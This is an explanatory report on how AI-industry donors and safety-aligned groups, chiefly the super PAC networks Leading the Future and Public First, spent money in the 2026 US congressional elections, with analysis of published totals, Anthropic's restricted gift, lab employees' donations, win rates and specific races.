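Donors on both sides of the AI debate tried to influence AI law by helping to elect members of Congress in 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI money contributed little to that result because most of it went to primaries or safe seats, though it may have tipped a few close races.

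### The networks and their donors

Most of the money passed through super PACs and 501(c)(4) non-profits. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. A 501(c)(4) can do some political work without disclosing its donors.

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter federal framework. It supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has a large stake in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Those four people supplied about 93% of the $80.8 million recorded on Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*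 page, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The network copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 against candidates sceptical of cryptocurrency.

Public First appeared a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and promote stricter regulation. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead its super PACs for their respective parties. Dario Amodei gave $1 million (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic gave much more to a related 501(c)(4), Public First Action. Adam Kovacevich, head of a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*) that Leading the Future might not exist if Anthropic hadn't tried to advance state AI laws.

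Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). It ran ads against candidates Leading the Future had supported. Another group, Tomorrow Together, spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation, according to *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* (Riccardi).

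Many of the ads didn't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies and another that repeated President Trump's praise for a Utah Republican. A victory for either candidate is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of AI.

### Why the published totals differ

The totals cover different dates, groups and kinds of spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a figure for primaries alone, while *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives one for the whole election cycle. A syndicated report in NDTV Profit relies on Public First's own figure.

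| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | Over $37 million | The two largest networks | Los Angeles Times |
| 26 June | Over $50 million | All AI super PACs | Rogelberg |
| 14 October | $48 million | Safety groups and individual donors, but not their opponents | Curi |
| 29 October | $50.7 million | The two largest networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| 5 November | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests | Stan |
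| Early November | At least $54 million | Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
| Early November | Over $63 million | Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million on the general election. The total nearly matches the $37.3 million that Citation Needed lists for federal races. The $54 million probably also includes state contests, such as the one for governor of Florida, and the network's other costs.

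Leading the Future also claimed to have raised more than its filings show. In April it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The gap of about $60 million may consist of pledges and of gifts to the network's 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which doesn't name its donors.

Public First's $63 million is harder to check. If AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional seats and Leading the Future spent $37 million of that, the others spent about $42 million combined. At least $21 million of Public First's figure must then have gone to something else, perhaps state races or ads about AI policy with no call to vote.

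Even the largest of these totals is small compared with the $445 million Elon Musk spent on the elections. The totals also leave out much of what AI investors gave. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million altogether, mainly to Republicans. Less than half of their political money therefore went through Leading the Future.

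### Anthropic's restricted gift

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action but barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Journalists widely assumed that the money would pay for election ads, and Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, even described the group as a super PAC. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction, which neither organisation had disclosed. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors.

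Public First Action had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge implies that the same restriction covers Anthropic's later gifts.

The restriction doesn't fully separate Anthropic from the elections. If its money pays for Public First Action's educational work, the group can save other donors' money for campaigns. Educational spending also raises the amount the group can spend on politics, because lawyers usually interpret tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep political activity below half of its spending. A group that spent $40 million from Anthropic on education could therefore spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Educational ads can also look much like campaign ads. One Public First Action ad said New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman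 Josh Gottheimer, then asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards.

Most of the other donors are anonymous. Transformer calculated that by April Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, and that none of this money could have come from Anthropic's restricted gift. Six people had given to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. The anonymous donors could be effective-altruist philanthropists, Anthropic shareholders or people with no connection to either. Unless Public First names them, neither it nor its critics can use the $5.5 million to settle the funding charge.

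Leading the Future's super PACs named their donors, which made them more open about their funding than a network that campaigns for transparency. They were less open about their spending. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

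### Gifts from lab employees

Employees can also give directly to a candidate, up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's staff had made 302 of these donations, totalling more than $880,000, and OpenAI's staff had made 162, totalling more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Anthropic's staff gave the most to Alex Bores ($186,000), the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener (over $110,000), who wrote California's SB 53.

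A direct gift is worth more to a candidate than the same amount spent by a super PAC, because the campaign controls the money and can use it to hire staff or hold rallies. But the amounts are small. The $186,000 in direct gifts to Bores was about 1% of the $19 million that super PACs eventually spent supporting him.

*OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that supported him, while company president Brockman's network was attacking him. News reports that treat Leading the Future as representing OpenAI therefore leave out a split within the company.

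Staff at Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours also gave to Bores or Wiener. These donations are some of the clearest evidence that the network around effective altruism has entered electoral politics. Anyone can look them up, but the network also gave through Public First Action, and outsiders cannot trace that money.

### Why win rates mislead

By early November, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed had won seats in Congress (85%), and 10 of the 17 candidates Public First backed had won (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races, including the Mississippi Senate race, were still uncalled, so its total could rise to as many as 43 (90%).

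Leading the Future's high win rate mainly reflects which candidates it chose, because it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 98% chance of winning and eight who each had a 50% chance would expect about 43 winners even if its money had no effect.

Fairshake's election results show the same pattern. Its spokesman claimed that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. But according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

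The opposite claim, that AI money failed almost everywhere, also needs care, because a candidate's party explains the results better than the source of the candidate's AI money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election, and the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine. Crypto and AI spending on the losing side came to $74.7 million, but $64 million of that was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race. Most of the AI money in her list of losses went to Republicans, in a year when Democrats won in places such as Texas. Republicans backed by Public First, which was on the side that wanted more regulation, often lost too.

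### What campaign spending can do

The effect of campaign money is hard to measure because groups spend most where they expect a close race. An incumbent in trouble may attract a lot of money and still lose, which makes the money look useless or even harmful.

In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt reduced this problem by comparing repeat contests between the same House candidates, to see whether the vote changed when their spending did. An extra $100,000, or about $250,000 in today's money, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing and mail. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Persuasion was more likely to work in primaries, where voters can't choose by party.

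Neither study covers a campaign like the one against Bores, in which outside groups spent millions on a primary. But they suggest that Leading the Future was sensible to put almost three-quarters of its federal spending into primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

Losing candidates may overestimate how much the money affected their races. Al Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed" in a Republican primary in Montana after an OpenAI-linked super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. At Levitt's rate, that spending would have moved the vote by about one percentage point, and Olszewski lost by 30. Even if the effect were several times larger in a primary, it would not explain his defeat.

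### Alex Bores in New York

Bores entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in October 2025. Leading the Future chose him as its first target the next month, when he "wasn't even close to frontrunner status", according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and other super PACs brought the total on his side to $19 million. On 23 June he finished second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

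Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, which weakens any claim by Leading the Future that its $8 million beat $19 million. The attack on Bores seems to have helped him in some ways. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) judged that the ads on both sides had mainly raised his profile. Nathan Calvin of Encode claimed that the backlash had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

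The attack probably turned some voters against Bores but also brought him publicity and money that he might not otherwise have had. The result doesn't show which effect was larger. Without the attack, he might have won, or finished third with few people noticing.

His defeat did little for Leading the Future's policy aims. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so a voter who cared only about AI regulation had little reason to prefer either candidate. After his victory, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either AI company.

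The two sides of the AI industry had already clashed in Illinois in March, although Kovacevich said in June that no other race had drawn both of them. Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. in a Democratic primary, and a Public First super PAC spent about the same opposing him, according to Fortune (2026). Jackson, the candidate backed by Leading the Future's money, lost to Donna Miller. Crypto money complicates the comparison, because Fairshake spent more than $800,000 against another of Miller's opponents.

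### Darline Graham in South Carolina

Leading the Future spent more in the general election on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024, than on any other candidate. Published totals for its spending on her range from $4.1 million on 4 November to $5.2 million in a later count by Citation Needed. Part of the money came from Building the Future, a new super PAC that backs pro-data-centre candidates and began running ads in mid-October. Graham won 46.5% of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

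The $5 million wasn't enough to overcome a very large swing against Graham's party. She might have lost by more without the ads, so her loss doesn't show that they had no effect. It also doesn't show that AI money cost her the seat, although Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". Comparing Graham with similar Republicans who had no AI money, many of whom also lost, would help separate the effect of the money from that of the swing.

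### Where the money may have mattered

AI money is most likely to have decided extremely close races. The side that wanted more regulation won all three such races.

In California's 34th district, the Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez faced Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. Leading the Future backed Gomez. Guardrails Alliance spent heavily against him and spent $300,000 supporting Gonzales-Torres. The race was too close to call the morning after the election, but Gomez later lost. The national swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain that result. But Levitt's estimate concerns candidates' own spending, and voters may have wanted a more left-wing member regardless of the money spent.

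Aaron Flint, a Republican whom Leading the Future supported in Montana, also lost a race that was at first too close to call. Guardrails Alliance had planned to spend $1.2 million against Flint, Gomez and a third candidate (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Its ads could have changed the result if they moved the vote by even one point, but Flint could have lost to the national swing without them.

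In the third case, Valerie Foushee narrowly beat a progressive challenger in a North Carolina primary after a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million supporting her. If safety donors saved her seat, they helped a legislator who had questioned the AI Safety Institute's focus on existential risk.

### Effects on legislators and donors

A super PAC can influence legislators without swaying any voters. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending signals to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning them not to lead a push for regulation without the industry, while Public First was promising to help those who did. Public First may have benefited from the mistaken belief that Anthropic's $20 million was available for campaigns, since legislators who expected Public First to protect them had less reason to fear an attack.

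Deterrence is hard to measure, but Leading the Future doesn't seem to have made its threat very credible. Its super PACs spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, all of it against Bores, according to Citation Needed. After he lost, a person familiar with the group's strategy said it was unlikely to attack anyone else in the same way, according to a news report reposted by Encode.

The attack also brought new donors into politics on the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, a crypto investor active in New York's effective-altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because he feared that a rich, ruthless group would silence politicians. Cohen gave a similar reason for his $500,000. Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after protests from OpenAI employees. Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said in October that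 he would not give again. If the campaign against Bores caused these reactions, it cost Leading the Future at least $25 million in lost donations, more than three times the $8 million the group spent on the ads.

Some of the winners the network backed have already disagreed with its position. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates it supported most, wants federal guardrails and says AI "could also destroy our kids".

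Leading the Future may not need many reliable allies, though, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Even if all 56 senators on the Democratic side supported an AI law, at least four Republicans would have to join them, and Trump could still veto it.
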